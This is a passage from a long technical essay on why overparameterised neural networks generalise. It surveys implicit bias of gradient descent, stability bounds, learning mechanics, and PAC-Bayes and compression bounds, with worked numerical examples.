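This is compatible with Feldman's argument because the two involve different kinds of exception. The other cows could have helped to predict the label of a cow on sand, but the newcomer could not have predicted the taste of the red-spotted papaya from anything else they had eaten. Real datasets contain both kinds. According to the 2025 survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings that require memorisation resemble typical datasets.

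Bayat and colleagues also tried to discourage harmful memorisation. They trained two networks on separate halves of the data and used each network's mistakes on the other half to identify examples that a network could fit only by memorising. They then trained another network with more emphasis on those examples. On photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, accuracy on the combination of bird and background with the lowest accuracy rose from 72.6 to 88.1 per cent, while average accuracy fell from 97.3 to 90.4 per cent.

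## What decides which perfect fit training finds?

A model that recognises cows and a model that relies on the background and memorises the exceptions can both fit the same photographs perfectly, so empirical risk minimisation ranks them equally. Such ties did not matter in the classical theory, because under uniform convergence every model in the class has a training error close to its expected error. Once a class can fit any labels, the tied models range from nearly optimal to useless, and minimising training error does little to determine which one training will return. In linear regression with 1,000 examples and 1,100 features, for instance, the weights can change in 100 independent directions without affecting any training prediction.

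Something other than the training error must therefore determine which perfect fit training finds, and one candidate is the training algorithm. Researchers use the term *implicit bias* for an algorithm's tendency to find some fits rather than other equally good ones, without being programmed to. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys what they have proved about it. The clearest results concern linear models.

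### Why gradient descent finds the shortest weights

Take again the single training example with features (1, 2) and label 5, which many different weights fit exactly. If the loss is half the squared error, its gradient is the error times the features, and each step of gradient descent is

w ← w − η · (w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2).

With a step size of 0.1 and a start at zero, the weights move as follows:

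| Step | Weights | Prediction | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | −5 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | 3.75 | −1.25 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | 4.375 | −0.625 |
| limit | (1, 2) | 5 | 0 |

Every step is a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights stay on the line through zero in that direction. This line meets the set of exact fits at one point, the minimum-norm solution.

The general proof has the same structure:

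1. The gradient of the squared error is a sum of the training inputs, each multiplied by the model's error on it. Weights that start at zero are therefore always some weighted sum of the training inputs.
2. If the step size is small enough and an exact fit exists, the training error tends to zero. The limit, ŵ, is an exact fit and still a weighted sum of the training inputs.
3. Let v be any other exact fit. Both v and ŵ give the same prediction on every training input, so v − ŵ is perpendicular to all of these inputs, and therefore to ŵ.
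4. By Pythagoras, the squared length of v is the squared length of ŵ plus that of v − ŵ. So v is longer than ŵ.

For v = (3, 1), the difference is (2, −1), and the squared lengths are 10 = 5 + 5.

Which perfect fit training finds depends on the starting point. From (3, 0), the same procedure ends at (3.4, 0.8), the exact fit closest to (3, 0). Using one randomly chosen example at a time makes no difference, since each step is still a multiple of a training input. But some other algorithms, such as AdaGrad, can take steps outside the span of the data. AdaGrad divides each weight's update by the size of that weight's past gradients. Here, the second weight's gradient is always twice the first's, so the division makes the two updates equal. Starting from (0, 0), AdaGrad therefore ends at (1.67, 1.67), another perfect fit but not the shortest.

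### The widest margin in classification

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m is the model's output times the true label (+1 or −1). This loss is positive however large m is. If some weights classify every training example correctly, doubling them lowers the loss further, so no finite weights minimise it. Zhao points out that the meaningful question is then which direction the weights grow in.

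In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed which perfect fit gradient descent finds for linear classifiers. After t steps, the weights are approximately ŵ · log t, where ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. These weights define the *maximum-margin* classifier, whose dividing surface is as far as possible from the nearest training examples. A support vector machine computes the same classifier by maximising the margin explicitly. Gradient descent approaches it from any starting point and with any sufficiently small step size, although the loss has no explicit term for distance.

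This happens because the examples nearest the surface come to dominate the gradient. Suppose there are two positive examples, with features (1, 1) and (4, 0). At zero weights they count equally, so the first step is in the direction (5, 1). The maximum-margin direction is (1, 1), which depends only on the first example. Once the weights reach (5, 5), the margins are 10 and 20. Each example is multiplied in the gradient by about e^(−m), where m is its margin, so the first example now counts about 22,000 (e¹⁰) times as much as the second.

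The approach is very slow. The loss falls as 1/t, but the distance from the maximum-margin direction generally falls only as 1/log t, so halving the distance takes the square of the number of steps, say a million instead of a thousand. Soudry's team suggested that this is why training can remain worthwhile long after the training error reaches zero. They trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without regularisation:

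| Epoch | Training error (%) | Validation loss | Validation error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 0.52 | 12.4 |
| 400 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 9.1 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 1.01 | 8.92 |
| 4,000 | 0 | 1.18 | 8.9 |

The validation loss more than doubled while the validation error fell, so stopping at the lowest validation loss in the table would have kept the model with the highest error. As the weights grow, the model becomes more confident in all its predictions, including the wrong ones. The logistic loss of a wrong prediction with margin −1 is 1.31, and tripling the weights raises it to 3.05 without changing the prediction.

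The direction also depends on the loss. Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that gradient descent need not approach the maximum margin if the loss falls off too slowly for large margins. They also showed that, with the exponential loss, gradient descent approaches the maximum margin much faster if the step size grows as the gradient shrinks.

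### What carries over to deep networks

A deep network without its nonlinear functions, called a *linear network*, still computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but its weights are spread over several layers. Vardi reports that if the layers are fully connected, training again approaches the maximum margin, as long as the loss tends to zero. If each layer instead multiplies each feature by a separate weight, training tends towards solutions that use few features. For one positive example with features (1, 2), the fully connected network approaches the direction (1, 2), while a two-layer network of the second kind approaches (0, 1), which gives the first feature no weight. Both networks can represent the same functions and are trained with the same loss and algorithm, so the difference comes from how their weights are arranged.

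For networks with nonlinear units, the main theorem covers *homogeneous* networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. For example, doubling the weights of a three-layer network that uses max(t, 0) and has no added constants multiplies its output by eight. Once the loss is low enough, the weights of a homogeneous network converge in direction to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for the maximum margin. Satisfying these conditions does not guarantee that the margin is at its maximum. The margin is also measured relative to the length of the network's weights, and it is unclear which functions this favours. Vardi describes the implicit bias of residual networks, which have connections that skip layers, as not well understood.

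The theorem also describes infinitely long training. In some linear networks, if training instead stops at a fixed loss such as 10⁻¹⁰, the size of the starting weights determines which solution training tends to find.

Regression is harder still. Vardi and Shamir showed in 2021 that even for a single unit computing max(t, 0), no general rule such as "smallest norm" describes where training ends up. Their counterexample has three data points. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, asked whether such cases are typical. For one or two units and random inputs with very many features, they found that gradient descent ends close to the minimum-norm solution but not exactly at it. The distance is of order √(n/V), where n is the number of examples and V is the total variance of the features. With 100 examples and a million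 features of variance 1, that is about 0.01, up to a constant. For the result to hold with features of variance 1, the number of features must be at least of order n².

Proofs for deep nonlinear networks mostly keep the weights near their starting values. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification*, by Li, Lei and colleagues, gives one of the strongest. It assumes that a linear approximation of the network around its starting weights could separate the classes with margin γ. A network with L layers trained on n examples then has a true risk of order L⁶/(nγ²), ignoring logarithms. Earlier bounds grew exponentially with depth. But the proof requires at least about L¹⁶/γ⁸ units per layer, which is 10²⁴ for ten layers and a margin of 0.1.

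### When every minimiser of the training error fails

The choice of algorithm can matter even for convex losses, where every local minimum is global. A construction by Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir, Srebro and Sridharan, which also appears in *Learning From An Optimization Viewpoint* (2012), shows how ERM can fail with such losses.

In the simplest version, a model is a weight vector w of length at most 1. Each example switches on a random half of the coordinates, and the loss is the length of the part of w that lies on those coordinates. The zero vector always has zero loss. With 10 examples and 10,000 coordinates, each coordinate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being off in every example, so about ten coordinates are never on in the training data. A vector of length 1 along one of them has zero training loss, but its true risk is 1/2 because that coordinate is on in half of new examples.

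So far the zero vector and the bad one have the same training loss, so ERM could still succeed by choosing the zero vector. But if we add a tiny term to the loss that rewards positive weights, the only minimiser of the training loss puts its length on the coordinates that never appeared, and its true risk is at least about 1/2. A small penalty on the length of w outweighs the reward and brings the minimiser back close to zero.

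This construction needs more than 2ⁿ coordinates for n examples, and some models whose training loss is very slightly above the minimum still predict well. Burla and Livni (2026), in *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, removed both limitations and settled a question that Feldman had left open. Their problem has only 6n coordinates. With probability at least 1/2, the unique minimiser fails by a constant amount, and so does every model whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum. For 10,000 examples, that means 60,000 coordinates and a margin of about one part in a million.

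Other algorithms learn every problem of this kind, with an excess error of order 1/√n whatever the number of weights. They include a single pass of SGD, ERM with a suitable length penalty, and gradient descent that stops early enough. In these problems, they work because they don't minimise the training loss too well. Gradient descent succeeds, for example, with n² steps of size n^(−3/2), which add up to 100 for 10,000 examples. On Burla and Livni's problem, it overfits once the step sizes add up to about a million, because its training loss is by then too close to the minimum.

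### Stability instead of capacity

If the class of models cannot explain such successes, the algorithm's stability might. An algorithm is stable if its losses change little when one training example changes. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues proved in *Learnability and Stability in the General Learning Setting* that stability is necessary and sufficient for learning, even in problems where uniform convergence fails and ERM cannot learn but another method can.

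Stability limits the gap between training error and true risk. Suppose the newcomer replaces one training papaya with a fresh one and retrains. The old papaya is now independent of the training data, so the retrained model's expected loss on it equals the expected true risk. Before the swap, the expected loss on that papaya was the expected training error. If the swap never changes a loss by more than β, the expected training error and expected true risk differ by at most β.

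Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, calculated β for SGD. They imagined two runs on samples that differ in one example, with the same starting weights and the same random choices:

- With probability 1 − 1/n, a step uses an example that both samples share. If the loss is convex and the step size is at most 2 divided by the loss's greatest curvature, the step cannot push the two weight vectors further apart.
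- With probability 1/n, the step uses the example that differs. If the slope of the loss is never more than L, the vectors move apart by at most 2Lα, where α is the step size.

On average, then, each step adds at most 2Lα/n to the distance. A distance between weights changes any loss by at most L times as much, so after all the steps

expected generalisation gap ≤ (2L²/n) · (sum of the step sizes).

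The bound does not depend on the number of weights. With a constant step size α and k passes over the data, it is 2L²αk. For L = 1, a step size of 0.01 and ten passes, it is 0.2. More data doesn't reduce the bound unless the step size also shrinks. If the loss also has a minimum curvature c, as it does with a length penalty, the runs keep moving back towards each other and the gap is at most 2L²/(cn), however long training lasts.

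Networks have non-convex losses, so a step on a shared example can push the two runs apart. Hardt and colleagues still proved a bound for the case where the step size at step t is at most a constant divided by t. For a suitable constant, the bound can grow as slowly as √T/n over T steps. But these steps shrink so quickly that by the second pass over 50,000 images, they are less than a fifty-thousandth of their original size.

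"Train faster, generalize better" recommends keeping training short, and its analysis also gives reasons why weight decay, dropout and limits on the gradient should help. But training time cannot be the whole explanation, because networks also fit random labels fairly quickly.

Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, object that stability bounds need a limit on the slope that holds for all weights, which non-convex losses do not provide. They instead analyse the path that training takes. Some combinations of the training outputs hardly move along this path, and Litman and Guo prove that any error left in combinations that don't move at all has no effect on test predictions. Under squared loss, they also prove that the change in test predictions is an exact linear function of the change in training predictions, even if the network's features change a lot. Computing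 this function requires knowing the path, so the theorem is better suited to analysing a completed run than to giving a guarantee in advance.

### Do most perfect fits already predict well?

According to a rival account, the optimiser contributes little to generalisation. The architecture may make functions that predict well so common among those that fit the training data that almost any method of finding a fit would work. Chiang, Ni and colleagues turned this into a thought experiment, which Burla and Livni call "guess and check": draw random weights until the network fits the training data, then test how well it predicts new data.

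To see when this would work, suppose that one in a million random parameter settings predicts perfectly and the rest predict at random. A network that predicts at random fits n binary labels with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

| Training examples | Share of settings that fit by luck | Lucky fits for each good one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | about 1,000 |
| 20 | about 1 in a million | about 1 |
| 40 | about 1 in a trillion | about 1 in a million |

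With 40 examples, nearly every perfect fit is good, even though good settings are rare and the class contains countless bad fits. This result depends on how common good functions are among random weights, which depends on the architecture and the problem.

The example also shows why the experiment is difficult. Finding one fit to just 40 labels already takes about a million draws, and for most problems that many draws would not include a perfect predictor. Burla and Livni note that guess and check is infeasible on realistic problems, so Chiang's team worked with substitute datasets and methods. Such experiments can show that gradient descent is unnecessary for good predictions on those tasks, but extending that conclusion to a network with millions of weights and 50,000 images requires extrapolation.

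Burla and Livni offer one reply, a convex problem on which guess and check must fail because every near-perfect fit is bad, yet SGD succeeds. So a property shared by typical minimisers cannot explain SGD's success on convex problems in general. They concede that they looked at typical minimisers but not at typical problems, so their result leaves open whether typical fits are good for neural networks on photographs.

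In a linear regression with two weights, the architecture and the distribution of random weights determine the average of the perfect fits, and gradient descent from zero removes the scatter around it. Suppose someone draws both weights from a standard normal distribution and keeps the draws that fit the example with features (1, 2) and label 5. The remaining draws have the form (1, 2) + c · (2, −1), where c is random and averages zero. Their average is exactly the solution that gradient descent finds, but each draw also has a random component that the training data did not constrain. For a new input (2, −1), gradient descent's solution predicts 0, and the predictions of the random fits typically differ from that by about 2.2.

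Some evidence from large networks suggests that the architecture or the data decides which perfect fit training finds. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, review findings that quite different networks perform similarly and even learn similar functions. For example, two types of image generator produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. This makes it less likely that success depends on fine details of one design. But all these networks learned through variants of gradient descent, which could also explain the similarity.

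### Large steps and early stopping

Most proofs about implicit bias assume very small steps. But Wu, Wang and Fazel (2025) say in *Theoretical Insights on Training Instability in Deep Learning* that, in practice, the best training runs are constantly unstable, with oscillations and spikes in the loss.

On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature a, each step of gradient descent with step size η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηa. With a step size of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weights jump back and forth across the minimum but get closer to it. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5 and the jumps grow. They grow whenever the curvature exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. Simon and colleagues report that in networks trained with gradient descent on the full dataset, the greatest curvature typically rises to 2/η and then stays near it, a pattern known as the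 *edge of stability*. The weights oscillate, but because the loss is not a perfect bowl, the oscillation pushes them towards flatter regions. Hardt's bound for convex losses also requires a step size small enough that the curvature is below 2/η.

The step size therefore helps determine which perfect fit training finds. Consider a network with two weights, u and v, that multiplies its input by uv, and a single example with input 1 and label 1. Every pair with uv = 1 fits the example perfectly. If the loss is half the squared error, its curvature at such a point is u² + v².

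| Fit (u, v) | Curvature | Can training settle there with η = 0.1? | With η = 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | yes | yes |
| (4, 0.25) | 16.1 | yes | no |
| (10, 0.1) | 100 | no | no |

All three fits compute the same function, so the choice between them doesn't affect this network's predictions. In larger networks, fits with different curvature can predict differently. Simon and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Cohen's team that smooth downhill motion with a penalty on curvature describes the path of full-batch training well, even in realistic networks. It is still an open question why the penalty sometimes improves generalisation.

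In *Towards a Less Conservative Theory of Machine Learning*, Wu (2026) reports two results for simpler models. In overparameterised logistic regression, large steps make the loss oscillate locally but speed up training overall. In linear regression, early-stopped gradient descent "statistically dominates" a penalty on the squared length of the weight vector, whatever the problem.

The second result is surprising, since both methods keep the weights small. An example with one strong and one weak feature direction suggests why stopping early can be better. Suppose their variances are 1 and 0.01. After 50 steps of size 0.1, gradient descent has learned 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or 99.5 per cent, of the strong direction and 4.9 per cent of the weak one. A length penalty set to learn the same 4.9 per cent of the weak direction learns only 84 per cent of the strong one. If the weak direction is mostly noise and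 the strong one mostly signal, early stopping keeps more of the signal with the same protection against noise in the weak direction. It also ends training before a perfect fit, so its performance depends on which models training passes through on the way to one.

### From worst-case bounds to a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues conclude from work of this kind that researchers should seek theories that predict average behaviour and that experiments can contradict, rather than worst-case bounds. They call this programme *learning mechanics*, by analogy with physics. It describes training through a few aggregate quantities, such as the test loss or the greatest curvature, without following each weight.

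Some researchers point to several successes in predicting what training will find. When a network behaves almost linearly in its weights, theorists can accurately predict its average test error from the structure of the data. In linear networks, theorists can calculate the order in which training learns the components of a task, with the strongest first. The researchers also count the scaling rules that let engineers reuse a small network's training settings on a large one.

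Simon's team acknowledges that these successes have limits. Networks that behave linearly in their weights do not learn new features, and theories based on them often overestimate how much data a real network needs. Models that are nonlinear in both their weights and their inputs have been solved only in special cases. The team also lists as an open problem whether deep learning minimises some measure of complexity, and if so which one. Learning mechanics so far offers more of a plan for studying implicit bias than an explanation of it.

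The paper responds to several general objections. One is that decades of work have produced no theory. The paper replies that the success of deep learning is recent and that networks are unusually easy to measure, since researchers can record every weight and gradient. Another objection is that large language models are too complicated, to which the paper replies that partial theories of their components are already useful.

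*Quick Paper Review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, questions how useful learning mechanics is. It argues that the field has mainly explained phenomena people already knew about, and that its one notable practical success, the scaling rules, could have come from experiments or simple toy models. It also calls the reviewed paper's title too broad, because learning mechanics does not try to discover which algorithm a particular trained network has learned.

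A commenter argued that if sophisticated theories of training explain so little about the best current models, the missing explanation may lie in the data. The reviewer answered that, under the no-free-lunch theorems, generalisation has to reflect both some structure in the data and the bias of the learner, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data. This seems right, and Simon's team also wants a theory of data alongside a theory of training.

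As a network grows or trains on more data, its test loss falls along a power-law curve. As a demanding test of their programme, Simon and colleagues want a theory that uses measurements of the data, the architecture and the optimiser to predict the steepness of this curve before anyone trains the network. No existing theory can do this reliably in realistic settings.

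## Do older bounds based on compression already explain it?

Simon's team turned away from worst-case bounds, whereas Wilson draws the opposite lesson in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*. He grants that bounds based on capacity fail for large networks, but argues that another family of bounds, known for decades, explains the random-label results, benign overfitting and double descent. On this view, deep learning never required anyone to rethink generalisation. These older bounds depend on how much weight the analyst gave a particular model before seeing the data, not on the size of the model class.

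### Weighting the models in advance

The finite-class bound gives every model an equal share of the failure probability δ, but the shares can differ. Suppose the analyst assigns each model h a weight π(h) before seeing the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. For a single model, the one-sided version of Hoeffding's inequality is

P(R(h) − Rₙ(h) ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

Let h have the share δ·π(h). Setting exp(−2nt²) equal to that share and solving for t gives each model its own margin. By the union bound, the chance that any model exceeds its margin is at most the sum of the shares, which is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, therefore, every model satisfies

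R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + √[(ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)].

The class can be infinite, as long as its members can be listed. Equal weights give the finite-class bound, whose margin was 2.90 points for a million models, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05. If the analyst puts half the total weight on one favourite and divides the rest equally, the favourite's margin drops to 1.4 points, while the margin for each of the others rises only to 2.96. Strongly favouring one model raises the others' margins only slightly because the margin depends on the logarithm of the weight.

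For neural networks, the weights π(h) can come from file sizes. If the code is chosen so that no file is the beginning of another, the numbers 2^(−L), where L is a file's length in bits, add up to at most 1. They can therefore serve as weights, and ln(1/π(h)) becomes L·ln 2. Ordinary files don't meet this condition, and recording where each one ends adds about 2·ln L to ln(1/π(h)).

With 50,000 training examples, a gap below 20 points requires

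L·ln 2 + 2·ln L + ln 20 ≤ 2 · 50,000 · 0.20² = 4,000,

so L can be at most about 5,700 bits, or 700 bytes. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes up 32 million bits, so it would have to shrink more than 5,000-fold.

A network that fits random labels cannot be compressed that far. Anyone who had the images and the network's file could recover the labels, so the file must be at least about as long as the shortest description of the labels. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, argue that there are so few short files that fewer than one in 500 random label strings can be shortened by even ten bits. Random labels for CIFAR-10 take about 166,000 bits, and at that length the bound's margin is 107 percentage points. The bound is therefore vacuous for random labels but may not be for true ones, so it passes the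 test that capacity measures failed.

### A flexible class with a preference for simple fits

Wilson uses the term *soft inductive bias* for a preference that rules nothing out. The main example is a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term, such as 2ʲ·wⱼ² for the coefficient of xʲ.

Suppose a cubic has to pass through (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The line y = x does so, but so does y = x³, and so does any mixture w₁x + w₃x³ with w₁ + w₃ = 1. The penalty 2w₁² + 8w₃² is smallest at w₁ = 0.8 and w₃ = 0.2, whereas equal penalties would give 0.5 and 0.5. The fit leans towards the line. Adding a fourth point on the line, say (0.5, 0.5), removes the cubic term completely. (Wilson describes such a model as choosing the straight line outright, but with a squared penalty and few points it only comes close.)

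In Wilson's experiments, a penalised degree-15 polynomial did at least as well as both a quadratic and an unpenalised degree-15 polynomial on three problems of differing complexity, at every sample size. A penalised degree-150 polynomial gave sensible curves for structured data and also fitted pure noise exactly.

The same idea applies to network design. Wilson describes work on molecules, whose properties do not change when they rotate. Networks with a soft preference for rotational symmetry did about as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and much better on data where the symmetry was only approximate.

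According to Wilson, large networks acquire such a preference without an added penalty. As a network grows, the weight settings that still fit the data after small changes make up a larger share of all settings, and these take fewer digits to write down. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks compress better.

### Bounds for a whole region of weights

Tolerance to small changes enters the mathematics through *PAC-Bayes* bounds, which date from the 1990s. They cover a probability distribution Q over models instead of a single model. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every Q,

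average true risk ≤ average training error + √[(KL(Q‖π) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)],

where both averages are over models drawn from Q. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖π) is the average of ln(Q(h)/π(h)) over the same draws, and it measures how far Q has moved from the prior weights π.

Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,024 settings, so naming one takes 10 bits. If 256 of them fit the data equally well, Q can be spread evenly over all 256, and its divergence from the prior is only log₂(1,024/256) = 2 bits.

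Dziugaite and Roy used this in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (2017) to obtain what *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) calls the first non-vacuous bounds for deep networks. They trained networks by SGD to separate the MNIST digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They placed a bell-shaped distribution around each trained network, with a separate width for every weight, and centred the prior on the random starting weights. They then adjusted the distribution's centre and widths to minimise the bound. Widening the distribution lowers the divergence but eventually raises the training error.

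For a network with 471,000 weights, the divergence was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits, and the error bound was 16.1 per cent. The largest network had 2.4 million weights and a bound of 22.3 per cent. With random labels, the divergence was about 201,000 nats and the bound was vacuous. These bounds apply to a network that adds fresh noise to its weights at every prediction. The noisy version of the smaller network had a test error of about 3.4 per cent, compared with 1.8 per cent for the original.

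### Compressing image classifiers

*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018) combined PAC-Bayes with standard methods for shrinking networks. Its upper bound on the ImageNet error was 96.5 per cent, compared with 99.9 per cent for random guessing. The paper describes its bounds as far from tight.

Lotfi and colleagues compressed much harder. They started from random weights θ₀ and allowed training to move them only in d random directions:

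θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where P is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of d numbers. A random seed is enough to reproduce θ₀ and P, so the file needs to contain little more than w. They rounded each entry of w to one of a few learned values and stored the more common values in fewer bits. For CIFAR-10, they used 3,500 directions and seven values. Since log₂ 7 is 2.8, the file needed at most about 9,800 bits, or 1.2 kilobytes.

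| Dataset | Compressed size (KB) | Error bound (%) | Error bound with a prior trained on part of the data (%) | Error from guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 | 11.6 | 1.4 | 90 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.8 | 32.8 | 10.1 | 90 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 | 58.2 | 16.6 | 90 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 | 94.6 | 44.4 | 99 |
| ImageNet | about 46 | 93.5 | 40.9 | 99.9 |

(The sizes belong to the first column of bounds.)

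Wilson cites the 16.6 per cent bound for CIFAR-10 as evidence that such bounds can be surprisingly tight. Lotfi and colleagues got it by training a network on 80 per cent of the training images, centring the prior on the result, and computing the bound on the other 20 per cent. The bound was best when they did not change the network any further, which makes it in effect a held-out test. Lotfi and colleagues themselves argue that bounds obtained this way explain no more than a low validation error does, so the relevant figure for Wilson's argument is 58.2 per cent.

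The bounds without such a prior are loose, but they do respond to structure in the data. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with about 500,000 weights. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network compressed better and had the better bound. It lost this advantage when they shuffled the pixels, and every bound was 100 per cent when they shuffled the labels. Starting from a network trained on ImageNet lowered the CIFAR-10 bound from 58.2 to 35.1 per cent, because the changes needed for the new task fitted into a smaller file.

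They also compared SGD with gradient descent on the full training set. The bounds were 11.6 and 11.2 per cent on MNIST, and 74.7 and 75.3 per cent for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The randomness of SGD therefore does not seem necessary to obtain bounds like these, although the actual errors could still differ greatly when the bounds are near 75 per cent.

### The compressed network and the one in use

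With a file of 9,800 bits and 50,000 training examples, the gap between training error and test error can be about 26 points. If the bound on test error is 58 per cent, the compressed CIFAR-10 network must have misclassified roughly a third of its *training* images, which ordinary networks fit perfectly. The guarantee therefore covers a network that does not interpolate and is much worse than any network people would use.

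Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, make this objection with measurements. As they enlarged the training set, the compressed network's training error rose towards its test error, while the divergence hardly changed. They conclude that the bound mostly measures the quality of the compression scheme rather than what makes the original network generalise. Classical theory predicts this pattern for a small model class, because a fixed number of bits fits a large sample less well than a small one, so training and test error converge.

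Wilson replies that networks trained in a few random directions often perform nearly as well as the originals, and that being able to compress a network is informative in itself. The first point does not help much with a network that gets a third of its training images wrong. One could try to transfer the guarantee to the original network as Göring's team did, by adding the rate at which the two networks disagree on new images. But if the original gets 10 per cent of new images wrong and the compressed one about a third, they must disagree on more than 20 per cent, and the bound for the original would be about 80 per cent.

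The bounds also don't reliably tighten as networks grow. Lotfi and colleagues trained versions of one network at many widths. Larger versions could be compressed by a larger factor, but their compressed size still grew slowly. The best bound came from a network with only slightly more weights than training images, although networks larger than that usually predict better. Wilson cites this paper, among others, for the claim that recent bounds can tighten as networks grow, but the paper supports that only in a narrower experiment, which fixed the number of directions at 35,000. There the bound rose and fell again with width, as test error does in double descent, and Lotfi and colleagues expected it to worsen again at larger widths.

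### Bounds for language models

According to Wilson, Lotfi's team extended these bounds to language models in 2024, and Finzi's team did so in 2025. Together, the bounds apply to models with up to billions of parameters. The later bounds do not restrict training to a few random directions, so they cover models much closer to those in use.

The extension has to deal with an unbounded loss. A language model gives a probability to each possible next *token* (a word or part of a word), and its loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave to the actual one. Mixing in a little uniform random guessing bounds this loss. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 10 per cent guessing, every token has a probability of at least 0.1/50,000, so the loss is at most 19 bits. Tokens in a text are also not independent, so the proofs must either treat whole documents as the examples or use inequalities for dependent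 sequences.

A rough calculation shows why such bounds can avoid being vacuous. A common rule for using computing power efficiently, known as Chinchilla scaling, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. If each parameter takes 4 bits, the model's file contains 0.2 bits per training token. The prior-weighted bound, scaled up to a loss between 0 and 19 bits, then allows a gap of

19 · √(0.2 · ln 2 / 2) ≈ 5 bits per token,

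assuming the bound carries over to dependent tokens. Guessing costs 15.6 bits per token, so a model with a training loss of 4 bits would have a bound of 9, which is informative but far from tight.

Under this rule, the number of tokens grows in step with the number of parameters, so the 5 bits would be the same at every scale and could not explain why larger models do better. *Larger Language Models Provably Generalize Better*, by Finzi's team, offers a finer argument, and Wilson reports that its bounds describe the Chinchilla scaling laws. But Wilson also notes that many language models are not overparameterised. A good bound for them therefore does not explain why an image classifier can memorise its training set and still predict well.

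### How many settings of the weights fit the data?

A PAC-Bayes bound can cover interpolating networks directly if Q is the prior restricted to the settings that fit every training example. Suppose a share s of random settings does so. Within that set, Q is 1/s times as dense as the prior, so the divergence is ln(1/s), and the training error is zero. A sharper form of the bound for this case limits the average true risk of these networks to about

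(ln(1/s) + ln(n/δ)) / n.

If one setting in a million fits 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.26 per cent. With random yes-or-no labels, s is typically no more than about 2⁻ⁿ, so the exact bound is no better than the 50 per cent error expected from guessing.

The share s is the marginal likelihood that Wilson and Izmailov estimated. Zhang and Louis used a Gaussian process to estimate s and tested the resulting bound on two-class versions of MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. The bound stayed close to the actual error curves, was higher for the harder datasets, and rose as they corrupted more labels. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure computed from the trained weights took nearly the same values on all three datasets. The path norm, another measure based on the weights, fell from about 100,000 to about 0.1 on small training sets when they switched optimisers, although the test error barely changed.

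The Gaussian process does not model the optimiser and cannot represent features that a network learns during training. Zhang and Louis therefore use their bound to calibrate other measures and do not offer it as a full account of trained networks.

Sumio Watanabe's *singular learning theory* describes how the share of good parameter settings shrinks as the allowed loss falls. Let V(ε) be the prior probability of settings whose expected loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε, V(ε) is roughly proportional to ε^λ, where λ is the *learning coefficient*. If the loss is a quadratic bowl around a single best setting of d parameters, λ is d/2.

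Many networks instead have long valleys of equally good settings. In the earlier example of a network that multiplies its input by uv, with a target of 1, every pair with uv = 1 is optimal. The near-optimal settings form a strip along this curve with a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2, compared with 1 for two parameters in the ordinary case. A loss shaped like w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom than a bowl, has λ = 1/4.

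Bayesian learning averages predictions over all parameter settings, weighting each by its prior weight and its fit to the data. Its expected excess loss is about λ/n for large n, where λ depends on how degenerate the loss surface is around its best settings. The parameter count d only gives λ an upper limit of d/2, which supports Wilson's objection to measuring complexity by counting parameters. But the formula holds as the sample grows while the network stays fixed, whereas a heavily overparameterised network has far more parameters than training examples. SGD also does not draw its weights from the Bayesian distribution.

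### Simple classes or simple models?

Sterkenburg and colleagues object to presenting all this as an application of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring simpler explanations. The classical theorems are about simple *classes* of models, and the models in a simple class can themselves be convoluted. According to the newer accounts, training selects simple *individual models*, with short descriptions, small weights or smooth curves, from the many that fit perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that links such properties to good prediction. They suspect that calling these models "simple" hides a substantive assumption about the data.

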